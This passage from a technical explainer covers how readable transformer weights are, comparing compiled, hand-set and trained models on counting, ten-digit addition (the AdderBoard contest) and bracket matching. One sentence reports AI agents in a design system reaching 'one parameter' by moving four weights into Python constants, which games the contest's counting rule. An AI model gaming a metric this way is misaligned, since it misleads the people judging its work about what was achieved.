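The compressed sorting model was less faithful to the original. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

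The gap comes from `target_pos`, the variable for where each number should go. The compiled model stores it as a categorical variable, so in a list of three, position 2 is (0, 0, 1). The compressed model seems to store it as a quantity along one dimension. The second attention layer can use either encoding to send each number to the right place, but the vectors differ.

So a model can start from a known program, train on a loss that penalises intermediate steps that differ from the program's, and get the right answers, but still end up with a different encoding. The compiler's labels are then no longer a reliable guide to what the model encodes. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for compression, but also a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to use.

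### Known programs in weights that look trained

Compression also preserves much of a Tracr model's structure. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that any component that was entirely zero before compression remains zero afterwards. Instead of compressing the compiled models, they trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs' steps.

Their method relies on swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the counting program's input is "xacx", and we replace the output of its first MLP with what it would be for "aaxx". The marks change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1, so the answers change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The new transformer has to give the same changed answers when we make the same swap in its own first MLP. If it does, that MLP carries the right information, but other components could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues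 therefore also swapped the activations of components outside the intended circuit, and penalised the model if its answer changed.

They made 86 models, 85 of them from Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". In the counting model, the weights of the first MLP's output matrix have nearly the same distribution as in a transformer trained normally on the task. Tracr's version of the matrix is almost all zeros.

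A tool therefore can't find the circuits in these models just by picking out the nonzero weights. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-finding tools on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

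The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. The models' gradients were unusually small, which puts tools that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The known circuits also may not be perfectly accurate. Setting components outside the circuit to their average values had no effect, but setting them to zero did. Zeroing is known to be an unreliable test, so this result isn't conclusive. The models are also very small, and each does only one task.

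In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same technique to test whether one can tell that two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 trained variants of each. Their test compares the models' activations after allowing for any linear transformation, so rotating a model's coordinates wouldn't affect the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to each other but only 0.01 to the counting programs. The broad type of algorithm can therefore remain detectable even when mixed coordinates hide what individual weights do.

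### Interference weights in a trained transformer

In an ordinary language model, the features overlap from the start. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied how this overlap affects the weights of a one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

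They first replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, plus a term for the remaining error. Then they multiplied the matrices along each path through the model to get a "virtual weight" between each pair of meaningful things, such as an input token and a possible next token. Rotating the stream wouldn't change these virtual weights. There are about 331 million of them, more than 100 times the number of weights in the model.

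Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's loss (its prediction error on the training text). A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It is an interference weight, a side effect of fitting thousands of tokens into 256 dimensions. It does little damage because other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues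 ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and both are sensible continuations.

As in the toy model of interference weights, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better than size does, but only among the most effective weights. These are overwhelmingly helpful, and in each part of the model the most effective one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights are mixed together at lower effectiveness, and a great many weights at the bottom of the ranking hardly matter. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

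Even so, the model didn't become sparse enough to read. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights helped at least slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total help, but that is still some eight million weights, more than the original model has. They suspect that the coordinates are the problem, since a model can be "dense in one basis but sparse in another". For example, many separate connections between tokens might reduce to a few rules about which parts of speech follow each other.

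### Searching for better coordinates

One response is to look for those better coordinates in the weights themselves. The rotated 2-by-2 matrix from the counting program shows why this might work. It has no zeros, but its rows are identical, so it is the column (1, 1) multiplied by the row (−0.5, 0.5). It therefore still reads one direction and writes to one other. Parameter decomposition splits each of a model's matrices into a sum of simple pieces like this.

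Weights can be split into a sum of pieces in endless ways, so the method needs further requirements. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces should also leave the output unchanged. This rules out two pieces that only seem unnecessary because they cancel each other out. Since nobody can test every combination, the training procedure searches for those whose removal changes the output most.

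Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs an average of only 205 of them at each token. Many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text. They also used the pieces to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

The decomposition isn't exact, though. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to around 2.95, about what the original model had reached after 11% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations did limited damage, but a longer, 160-step search completely changed the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack.

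In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone can't determine which decomposition is right, because they don't show which directions the model uses. Their method, ASPD, ties each piece of a decomposed weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations and checks the pieces against that matrix's output instead of relying on the model's final output.

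They compared ASPD with VPD, the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, on one matrix from each of three models. A language model was given four passages on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

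VPD's pieces could be told apart no better than chance in Gemma and barely better in Qwen. Edits gave a similar result in Qwen, where removing the ASPD pieces linked to a feature was 6.7 times as precise as removing random pieces, but removing the linked VPD pieces was only 0.9 times as precise. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and VPD might do better with more tuning, but adding their own training signal to it helped only a little. For now, the search for better coordinates works on individual matrices of models with billions of weights. The largest model Cao and colleagues decomposed completely was GPT-2 small, and some of its pieces were still too broad. One responded to any token after a name, although the task required a response to the token after a particular name.

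### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

Another response is that part of the model already has good coordinates. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which the second matrix writes to the residual stream.

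We would expect this from the rotation argument, and Arora and colleagues suggest the same explanation, which is that training pushes features to line up with the neurons but much less with the coordinates of the residual stream.

About 200 neurons, chosen using a better estimate of each neuron's influence, reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly when all the other neurons were set to their averages. This circuit is as small as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed largely because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret.

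Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their search returned 257 neurons. They used automatically written descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't alter the top answer, so its role is less certain.

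Few of Llama's neurons matter for a given task, but those neurons can still have a great many connections, so these results don't make its weights sparse. To recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb form, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections between neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

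## Ten-digit addition with hand-set and with trained weights

Comparing a compiled counting program with a language model can't show how much readability depends on how the weights were produced, because the two do such different jobs. Ten-digit addition allows a closer comparison. In early 2026, about two dozen people, many of them working with AI agents, built tiny transformers just to add two ten-digit numbers, some with hand-set weights and some with trained ones.

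### The AdderBoard contest

The task comes from AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos maintains. It began when he asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to each train the smallest transformer they could for adding ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people soon built far smaller ones.

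An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It has to use attention and write the answer one digit at a time, with each new digit appended to the input for the next. The code around the model must be able to run any other transformer, so it can't do any of the addition. The two-digit adder from the first section wouldn't qualify, because it leaves the carrying to Python. Contestants can choose the input format, and some write the numbers backwards so that the units come first, which is the order people use when adding on paper.

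The model with the fewest parameters wins. A number that appears in several places counts once, and fixed position signals such as sine waves don't count.

On the April 2026 leaderboard, the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. In March, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) had described a trained model with 57 parameters in *MicroAdder*, but it wasn't on the leaderboard. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent designed a hand-set model with five parameters in October. All four models got every test sum right.

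### A hand-set adder, part by part

The record entries are compact, so it is better to start with a larger design. *MLX 343 param qwen3 adder*, by N8python, gives the code for a hand-set adder with 343 weights, about half of them zero. The adder uses the standard architecture of Qwen3, a family of open language models, reduced to two layers and five residual coordinates.

The input is 24 tokens long: a 0, the ten digits of the first number with the units first, two more 0s, the ten digits of the second number, and a final 0. The model then writes the answer, also units first. At the latest token, the five coordinates hold:

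1. a constant, 100
2. the latest digit
3. the sum of the previous pair of digits, and later the answer
4. the carry
5. the sum of the current pair of digits

Each layer has two attention heads, one for each of the numbers being added. The heads in the first layer fetch the previous pair of digits, which are always 23 and 11 tokens back. The heads in the second layer fetch the current pair, which are always 22 and 10 tokens back.

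The heads can find the right tokens because Qwen3 rotates queries and keys by position, here by one radian per token. The queries and keys are computed from only the constant coordinate, so each score depends only on the distance between two tokens. The query weights set a starting angle so that the query nearly lines up with the key at the right distance. The right token then gets about 2,000 times as much attention as the token with the second most.

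To find out whether there is a carry, the model compares the previous pair with the digit it has just written. Suppose the pair added up to p and the model wrote o. Without a carry, p − o is 0, or −1 if that column had received a carry itself. With a carry, p − o is 10 or 9. Two neurons in the first MLP tell these cases apart:

carry = ReLU(p − o) − ReLU(p − o − 1)

Each neuron computes a hinge function, which stays flat up to a certain point and then rises in a straight line. Subtracting one hinge from another that starts one unit earlier gives a step. If p − o is 10, the result is 10 − 9 = 1. If p − o is 0 or −1, both hinges are flat and the result is 0.

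The second MLP adds the carry to the sum of the current pair. It then uses three hinges to turn this total, t, into a single digit, s:

s = ReLU(t) − 10 ReLU(t − 9) + 10 ReLU(t − 10)

When the total t is 9 or less, only the first hinge contributes, so s equals t. When t is 10 or more, the second hinge is always 1 more than the third, so their weighted sum subtracts exactly 10 from t. For example, a total of 12 gives 12 − 30 + 20 = 2.

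The value s still has to become one of ten possible tokens. The model gives each digit d a score and writes the digit with the highest one. The obvious score is −(s − d)², which is largest when d is closest to s. But the read-out is a matrix, so it can only multiply s by constants and add the results, and it can't square s. Expanding the formula solves the problem:

−(s − d)² = 2sd − d² − s²

The last term is the same for every digit, so dropping it leaves 2sd − d² without changing which digit scores highest. For each digit, 2d is a fixed weight on s, and −d² is a fixed number. If s is 2, the digits 0 to 4 score 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The scores form a parabola with its peak at s, so any s between 1.5 and 2.5 also produces a 2. The same parabola can be used to look up addresses in a memory, as in the computer built into transformer weights that a later section describes.

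These are the first three steps for 17 + 25:

| Column | Previous pair's sum (p) | Last digit (o) | p − o | Carry | Current pair's sum | Total (t) | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 12 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0s in the input serve as the "previous pair" for the units. The model then writes eight more zeros, and the answer read backwards is 42.

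A reader who knows all this can predict the model's mistakes. For 14 + 25, it writes a 9 and then a 3. If someone replaced the 9 with a 0 before the next step, p − o would be 9 instead of 0, so the model would add a carry that doesn't exist and write a 4 instead of a 3.

### A trained adder with 57 parameters

Zarechnev and Claude's model, MicroAdder, also has five residual coordinates and takes each number's digits in reverse order. It has only one layer, with one attention head and two MLP neurons. Two of the coordinates hold a digit and the other three hold its position.

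The digits lie on an arc of a circle. Digit d is the point

( A cos(θ + dδ), A sin(θ + dδ) )

Training set the radius A to 11.07 and the step δ to about 7.7°, so the ten digits span about 69°. The arc lets the model add by averaging, as the interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains for a slightly larger version of the model. Attention splits about evenly between two digits, and the midpoint of their points on the arc indicates their sum. For example, the midpoint of 7 and 5 lies in the direction of 6, which is half their sum.

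The midpoint of 9 and 3 lies in the same direction from the centre of the circle as the midpoint of 7 and 5, but at a distance of 10.18 rather than 10.97. The trained model therefore has to map slightly different points to the same sum. In N8python's adder, both pairs give almost exactly 12.

The two MLP neurons detect the carry by pushing in opposite directions, much like N8python's two hinges. Their threshold is softer because they use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and their weights come from training. Two neurons seem to be the minimum, since a version with one got only 60% of the digits right.

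To choose a digit, the model takes the dot product of its final two-coordinate vector with each of the ten points on the arc. This is N8python's read-out without the −d² term, which corrects for larger digits being farther from zero. The correction is unnecessary here because all the digits lie on a circle, equally far from its centre. The model can therefore use the three numbers that define the arc both to read digits in and to write them out.

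The hardest part of MicroAdder to interpret is a matrix of ten numbers that the model uses in three ways. The matrix maps the two coordinates of each digit to the five that attention moves between positions, writes the two neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, and finally reduces the five coordinates to two for the comparison with the arc. We know all three uses, but an individual entry has no meaning of its own. Changing an entry to improve one use would also affect the other two.

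### How its authors worked out the mechanism

Zarechnev and Claude began with a trained model of 242 parameters and looked for parameters they could remove. An early version allowed the digits to lie on an ellipse, but the ratio of width to height came out at 1.005, so they made it a circle and saved a parameter. One row of the query and key matrix was nearly zero, so they removed it. They noticed that the MLP wrote mostly in directions that the read-out used, so they used one matrix for both. After each change, they retrained the model and ran the full test.

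This shows that the simpler design is enough for addition, but not that the earlier model worked the way Zarechnev and Claude thought, because retraining can find another solution. The model retrained with one matrix for both the attention values and the read-out got every sum right, even though the two separate matrices had pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. After the latest change, retraining also produced different scaling in the normalisation step. In the 67-parameter model, this step multiplied one digit coordinate by 6.57 and the other by 0.40. In the 57-parameter model, it multiplies both by about 3.5 and a position coordinate by 14.92. Zarechnev and Claude call that coordinate a position-dependent gate, but they don't say how it helps with adding.

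Their account of the carry also isn't consistent. The introduction says the model can't get carries from the digits it has already written and must work them out from the input. Later, they list carrying through the written digits among the things training discovered. The written digits are available, since N8python's adder uses them. It is still unclear which account is right, even though the model has only 57 parameters. Replacing a written 9 with a 0, as in the 14 + 25 example, would help to show which one is.

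Much of what is readable in MicroAdder comes from its design. People decided that the digits would lie on an arc, that attention would depend only on positions, and that one matrix would serve three purposes. They also fixed the position signals for the digits in advance. Training set only the values, such as the radius of the arc. Zarechnev and Claude also shaped the training data. They started with small numbers and at first made 80% of the examples heavy on carries, because a long chain like 9,999,999,999 + 1 almost never appears in random examples.

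MicroAdder is therefore good evidence that known coordinates make trained weights easier to read. Without the split between digits and positions, reading the weights would first have required finding where the digits were represented.

The training recipe may not be very dependable. The model learns by grokking, a sudden jump from memorised answers to a general method. Zarechnev and Claude report that a 74-parameter version grokked in all three training runs with the carry-heavy data, compared with about one in ten previously for a similar model. For the 57-parameter model, they list one random starting point that works. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, argues that claims of grokking should be supported by a success rate over many starting points and checked, where possible, by reading the model directly.

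Other trained adders use other methods. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes one that marks the carry from each column as 0, 1 or uncertain and settles the uncertain ones as it reads further. A column whose digits add up to 9 is uncertain because it produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. A model that writes the most significant digit first has to settle the carries before it starts writing.

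Training sometimes finds weights that a person might have chosen. The blog post *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* describes a small trained network in which the weights on neighbouring columns are roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, and the two digits in each column have similar weights. Anyone who knows about place value can interpret these weights. However, the network would not qualify for AdderBoard, because it mixes neighbouring tokens with a fixed filter instead of attention.

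### Reused numbers in hand-set designs

A single hand-set weight can also serve several purposes. Even N8python's adder, which is far from the record, has one in its first MLP. The number 60,353.3 looks meaningless at first, but it is roughly 30 × 44.7 × 44.7.

The 44.7 comes from RMSNorm, which Qwen3 applies before each attention layer and each MLP. The constant 100 is much larger than the other four entries, so RMSNorm always divides the residual vector by about 100/√5, or 44.7. The sum of the previous pair is divided twice before reaching the neurons, so its weight has to undo both divisions. The latest digit is divided only once, and its weight is −1,341.3, or about −30 × 44.7. The factor of 30 makes the neurons' inputs large, because Qwen3 uses a smooth activation function that resembles ReLU only for large inputs. Another set of weights divides by 30 afterwards.

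The constant 100 serves at least four purposes. It keeps the normalisation steady, sets where the hinges start, supplies the queries and keys, and provides the −d² in the read-out. Halving it to make the hinges start earlier would disrupt its other functions.

The third coordinate also has two uses. It holds the sum of the previous pair of digits, divided by 44.7, and the second MLP later adds the answer to it without clearing it first. The leftover value can be as large as 0.4, close to the 0.5 at which the read-out would choose the wrong digit. Extra entries in the read-out matrix, on the latest digit and the carry, reduce the error to about 0.1. Someone who read only those entries might reasonably think the carry was part of the final choice of digit.

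The simple formulas for N8python's adder are correct, but they don't appear directly in the weights. The second MLP needs only the total and a few constants, yet all 30 of its input weights are nonzero, and most of them make tiny corrections.

The contest rewards much heavier reuse. In the 27-parameter entry on AdderBoard, attention and the MLP share a matrix, which is close to what Zarechnev and Claude did in their trained model. The 10-parameter entry combines several constants into a single number for the carry and uses an algebraic identity to derive one set of gate weights from another. Its author had a 12-parameter version that constructed the carry hinge separately, so saving the last two parameters made the model harder to follow.

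Some entries also need extreme numbers. One with 33 parameters uses a factor of e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, to fix where attention goes, and needs double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits instead of the usual seven.

The 36-parameter adder in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* shows why precision can matter. As the model moves through a number, its attention to a marker at the start falls by a factor of ten with each token, which gives every digit its place value. The model keeps a running total of both numbers rather than adding column by column, subtracts the digits it has already written and chooses the next digit that leaves the smallest error. This method is easy to explain, but one activation has to hold the whole sum, which takes at least 11 decimal digits, more than the seven that single precision provides. A reader who rounds the activation to 3.2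 billion can't predict the last digit.

### What a parameter count leaves out

The five-parameter design in Ganesan's report is surprisingly easy to follow. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed it from the contest rules in eight minutes, at a cost of $1.05, and set the weights by hand. They are:

| Parameter | Value | Job |
|---|---|---|
| ω | 2π/10, or 36° | Angle for one digit |
| g | 2 | Turns an average of two digits into a sum |
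| λ | 60 | Makes attention sharp |
| κ | 30 | Makes the carry step sharp |
| β | 1.5ω | Threshold for a carry |

The model treats digits as angles on a full circle, so 7 is 7ω and 5 is 5ω. One attention head averages the current pair to get 6ω, and g doubles it to 12ω. The score for each digit k is

cos(12ω + carry × ω − kω)

Without a carry, this is largest at k = 2, because 12ω is one full turn plus 2ω. The circle takes off the ten, which N8python's adder needs three neurons to do. (The section after next describes trained networks that add on a circle in a similar way.)

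The other head compares the previous pair with the last digit written. It computes (p − o)/3 because it averages over three tokens. After the model adds the units of 17 + 25, this is 10/3, which is above the threshold of 1.5, so the model carries. N8python's adder uses the same carry rule, so a reader who understands the 343-parameter model already knows how the five-parameter one carries.

The difference is largely in where each model stores its structure. The position signal of the five-parameter model repeats every 11 tokens, which is the distance between matching digits in its input. Neither this signal nor the choice of a cosine for the read-out adds to the parameter count. Nobody could tell from the five numbers alone that the model adds.

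Almost any amount of structure can be moved from parameters into code. When the agents in Ganesan's system tried to get below five parameters, they "reached one parameter" within minutes by turning four weights into constants in the Python code. Under a stricter rule that counts any constant acting as a weight, the total was five again.

The parameter count also depends on the counting rule. The 36-parameter adder has 95 nonzero weights, but the figure of 36 leaves out those that only copy a value. *TinyAdder*, the code for this design, includes a variant with nine parameters that counts each distinct number once, which it describes as "pushing the rules". Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets the rules for another contest on the same task, where frozen numbers also count. MicroAdder has ten of these in its position signals, so its total under those rules could be higher than 57.

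Reducing the number of distinct weights can make a network harder to read. If two weights happen to be equal, storing them as one number saves a parameter, but the reader then has to find out whether they are equal for a reason. In the two-digit adder, for example, both layers have a query weight of 10. A contestant would count these as one parameter, although the two weights direct attention to different digits.

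Weight sparsity is a separate measure of how many connections are missing. N8python could remove all the zero entries without changing what the model does, which would reduce the number of entries from 343 to 167. There would be fewer connections to check, but the 60,353.3 would be as hard to understand as before.

### What the gap between the records means

A hand-set adder proves that a transformer of its size can represent ten-digit addition, but it takes a trained adder to show that some training procedure can find a solution.

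Zarechnev and Claude describe the gap as "the price SGD pays for not knowing the solution in advance" (SGD is a common form of gradient descent). They compared their trained model's 57 parameters with hand-set designs of 36 to 40 and put the ratio at 1.43. It rises to 5.7 against the 10-parameter entry on the April leaderboard, and to more than 11 against the October design. The trained model is the same in each comparison, so the ratio reflects the effort people have put into hand-set designs at least as much as the difficulty of finding a small solution by training.

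Neither record is a lower limit. Several contestants found that the accuracy of trained models dropped sharply below about 800 parameters, according to Papailiopoulos's notes on the contest. Better training methods and more weight sharing later brought the trained record down to 62 parameters, and someone might well train a model with 30.

Still, effort probably doesn't explain the whole gap. According to Zarechnev and Claude, part of their overhead consists of five normalisation weights that training requires, and part comes from softer carry thresholds. The designer of the 36-parameter adder doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn his design. Its very large output scores would probably make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in double precision. A person can choose any solution that gives the right answers, even one far from anything gradient descent would reach.

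None of this shows which kind of weights is easier to interpret. The smallest hand-set adders and the smallest trained ones have different architectures, and their builders were trying to make them small, not readable. Whoever set the weights by hand can explain them, which is a large advantage, but the explanation might be in that person's notes and not in the weights. The trained models also benefited from design.

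A fairer test would keep the architecture fixed. Someone could train N8python's two-layer network from random weights until it adds perfectly, then give both versions to readers who haven't seen either. The trained version would have the same 343 places for weights, but nothing would require half of them to be zero or a coordinate to be reserved for the carry. *pen is mightier than the gpu* lists a similar comparison, between its two-digit adder and a trained copy, as future work.

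## Matching brackets with constructed and with learned solutions

Bracket matching allows a closer comparison between designed and trained networks than the smallest adders do. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer can match brackets. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, then trained many two-layer transformers on the same task and found that most had not learned that solution.

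### Bounded Dyck languages

A string of brackets is correctly nested if every opening bracket is eventually closed and each closing bracket has the same type as the most recent opening bracket that is still open. "[]([])" is correctly nested and "([)]" isn't. The depth after each character is the number of brackets still open, so the depths in "[]([])" are 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The bounded Dyck language Dyck(k, D) contains every correctly nested string with k types of brackets and a depth of at most D. For example, "[]([])" belongs to Dyck(2, 2).

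These languages are a simple model of nested clauses, which rarely go more than three deep in natural language, according to Yao and colleagues. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that transformers of a fixed size can solve the task when depth is limited, but not when it is unbounded.

In the usual form of the task, the model predicts what may come next. After "[]([]", it should allow "(", "[" and ")", but not "]". *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) prefers this form to asking whether a whole string is correct, because incorrect strings that rule out shortcuts are hard to design.

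The bracket checker that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr relies on such a shortcut. It keeps a separate balance for each type of bracket and checks that no balance falls below zero and that all end at zero. Going by its code, it would accept "([)]", because the round and square brackets each balance separately. A reader can find this mistake in the program without running it, but a test would miss it if every incorrect string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

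### A design that looks up the open bracket

In Yao and colleagues' two-layer design, the vector for each token holds the bracket's type, a flag that is 1 for opening brackets, and the token's position as a fraction of the string's length. It also reserves two coordinates for the depth.

The first layer computes the depth. One head attends equally to all the brackets so far and reads +1 from each opening bracket and −1 from each closing one. If we ignore the marker that starts the string, the head's average is d/i, where d is the depth and i is the number of brackets so far. In "[]([]", the first, third and fifth brackets all have depth 1, but their averages are 1, 1/3 and 1/5.

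The MLP and the normalisation step turn this average into a point on a circle, at the angle

θ(d) = arctan( d / (D + 2 − d) )

Dividing both d and D + 2 − d by i doesn't change their ratio, so the angle depends only on the depth. With D = 2, the depths 0, 1 and 2 have angles of 0°, 18° and 45°. The circle is necessary because attention scores are products. If the model stored depths as plain numbers, a bracket at depth 1 would score higher with depth 2 (1 × 2) than with its own depth (1 × 1). The dot product of two points on the circle is 1 if the depths are equal and smaller if they aren't.

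The second layer looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. The score that token i gives to token j is

20D² × cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + 2 × (opening flag of j) + j/n

where n is the length of the string. These are the scores from the fifth bracket of "[]([])":

| Bracket | Depth | Depth term | Opening term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 80 | 2 | 0.17 | 82.17 |
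| ] | 0 | 75.89 | 0 | 0.33 | 76.23 |
| ( | 1 | 80 | 2 | 0.50 | 82.50 |
| [ | 2 | 71.55 | 2 | 0.67 | 74.22 |
| ] | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0.83 | 80.83 |

The lookup selects the round bracket, so the next closing bracket has to be ")". The final MLP also allows any opening bracket if the depth is below the limit D. When every bracket is closed, the lookup finds the start marker instead, and the string may end.

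Each term has a clear purpose. Without the opening term, the fifth bracket would attend to itself, because its own score would be 80.83 and the round bracket's would be 80.50. Without the position term, the first "[" and the "(" would have equal scores.

The design depends on an idealisation called hard attention, which Yao and colleagues use to make this head select only the highest-scoring candidate. An ordinary softmax would give the round bracket only about half of the attention, because the scores 82.17 and 82.50 are so close. The gap between candidates' scores also shrinks as strings get longer, so the network needs more precise numbers.

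In another design, by Yao and colleagues, each layer marks the innermost pairs as matched and later layers ignore them, so the network doesn't compute depth. In "[]([])", the first layer marks both pairs of square brackets and the second marks the round pair. This takes D + 1 layers, and the last one checks that no brackets are left unmatched. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) works through a similar design for one type of bracket and a depth of two, and *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) applies formal verification to it. Designed solutions can therefore have quite different attention patterns.

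### Accurate networks with unrelated attention patterns

The lookup design produces what Wen and colleagues call a stack-like pattern, in which each token attends almost entirely to the bracket at the top of the stack. The stack is a list of the brackets still open, with the most recent at the top. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained transformers, and Yao and colleagues thought their design explained the patterns.

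Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and 50 residual coordinates on strings from Dyck(2, 4) with fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most didn't have stack-like attention patterns. The patterns also changed with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the way the model encoded positions.

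Wen and colleagues trained 40 networks from different starting weights and compared their attention patterns on the string "]](((())))", summing the squared differences between each pair of patterns. The average was 2.20 with position signals and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. A change of coordinates can't account for the differences between networks, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the attention pattern.

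These networks can all be accurate because there is a way to match brackets without looking anything up. Suppose the second layer attends equally to all five brackets in "[]([]". Let the first "[" contribute a vector a, and let its closing bracket contribute −a. The "(" contributes b, and the inner pair contributes c and −c. The sum is

a − a + b + c − c = b

Only the unclosed bracket remains, and an MLP can determine its type. The value matrix and the MLP do all the matching, because the attention pattern is the same for every string of this length and so contains no information about the nesting.

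### The balance condition

A pair can cancel even if "[" and "]" get unequal attention, provided the ratio is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. For example, if every closing bracket gives the "[" three times as much attention as its partner "]", the pair still cancels when the "]" contributes −3a per unit of attention instead of −a, since 3 × a − 1 × 3a = 0. But if another closing bracket used a ratio of 2, it would be left with 2a − 3a = −a.

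This is Wen and colleagues' balance condition. Let e(open) and e(close) be the vectors that the second layer receives for a matching pair, and let e(q) and e(q′) be those for any two closing brackets after which something is still open. The condition is

( e(q) − e(q′) ) W_Q W_Kᵀ ( e(open) − e(close) )ᵀ = 0

The scores of "open" and "close" differ by the same amount for q as for q′. Softmax turns equal differences between scores into equal ratios of attention.

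Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer must satisfy this condition to make the best possible predictions at every length. They assume that the first layer's output for a bracket depends only on its type and depth, and that no bracket's contribution vanishes in the normalisation step. If matched pairs left a nonzero remainder, inserting a thousand of them into a string could make the remainders add up and outweigh the open bracket's contribution. After normalisation, the network could no longer predict which type to close. Conversely, if the condition holds and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, some value matrix and six-layer MLP solve the task. For networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N, the remainder can be nonzero but must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

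Equal attention satisfies the condition because all the differences are zero. Wen and colleagues trained networks with the attention weights fixed at zero and got over 99% accuracy, confirming that equal attention is enough in practice.

Unlike the attention maps, the condition also predicts accuracy on long strings. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, networks that violated the condition more tended to be less accurate. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for changes in the output when they put matched brackets in front of a string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. So the good solutions share a property that a person can state in one line, even though their attention patterns vary a great deal, but finding it required looking at queries, keys and values together.

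Yao and colleagues' design proves that a transformer can match brackets in a readable way, but these experiments show that a trained transformer can be accurate without resembling that design. Part of the difference seems to come from the designer's choice of coordinates. When Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed code that gave each combination of type and depth its own coordinate, the average variation between attention patterns fell from over 2 to 0.24. Most of the patterns they saw with fixed first layers still weren't stack-like, so known coordinates made the solutions more similar to each other but didn't make them match the design.

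### Reading one matrix at a time

Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about weights. They prove that a large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a close copy of any given smaller one, which one can uncover just by setting some of the random weights to zero. The theorem makes these assumptions:

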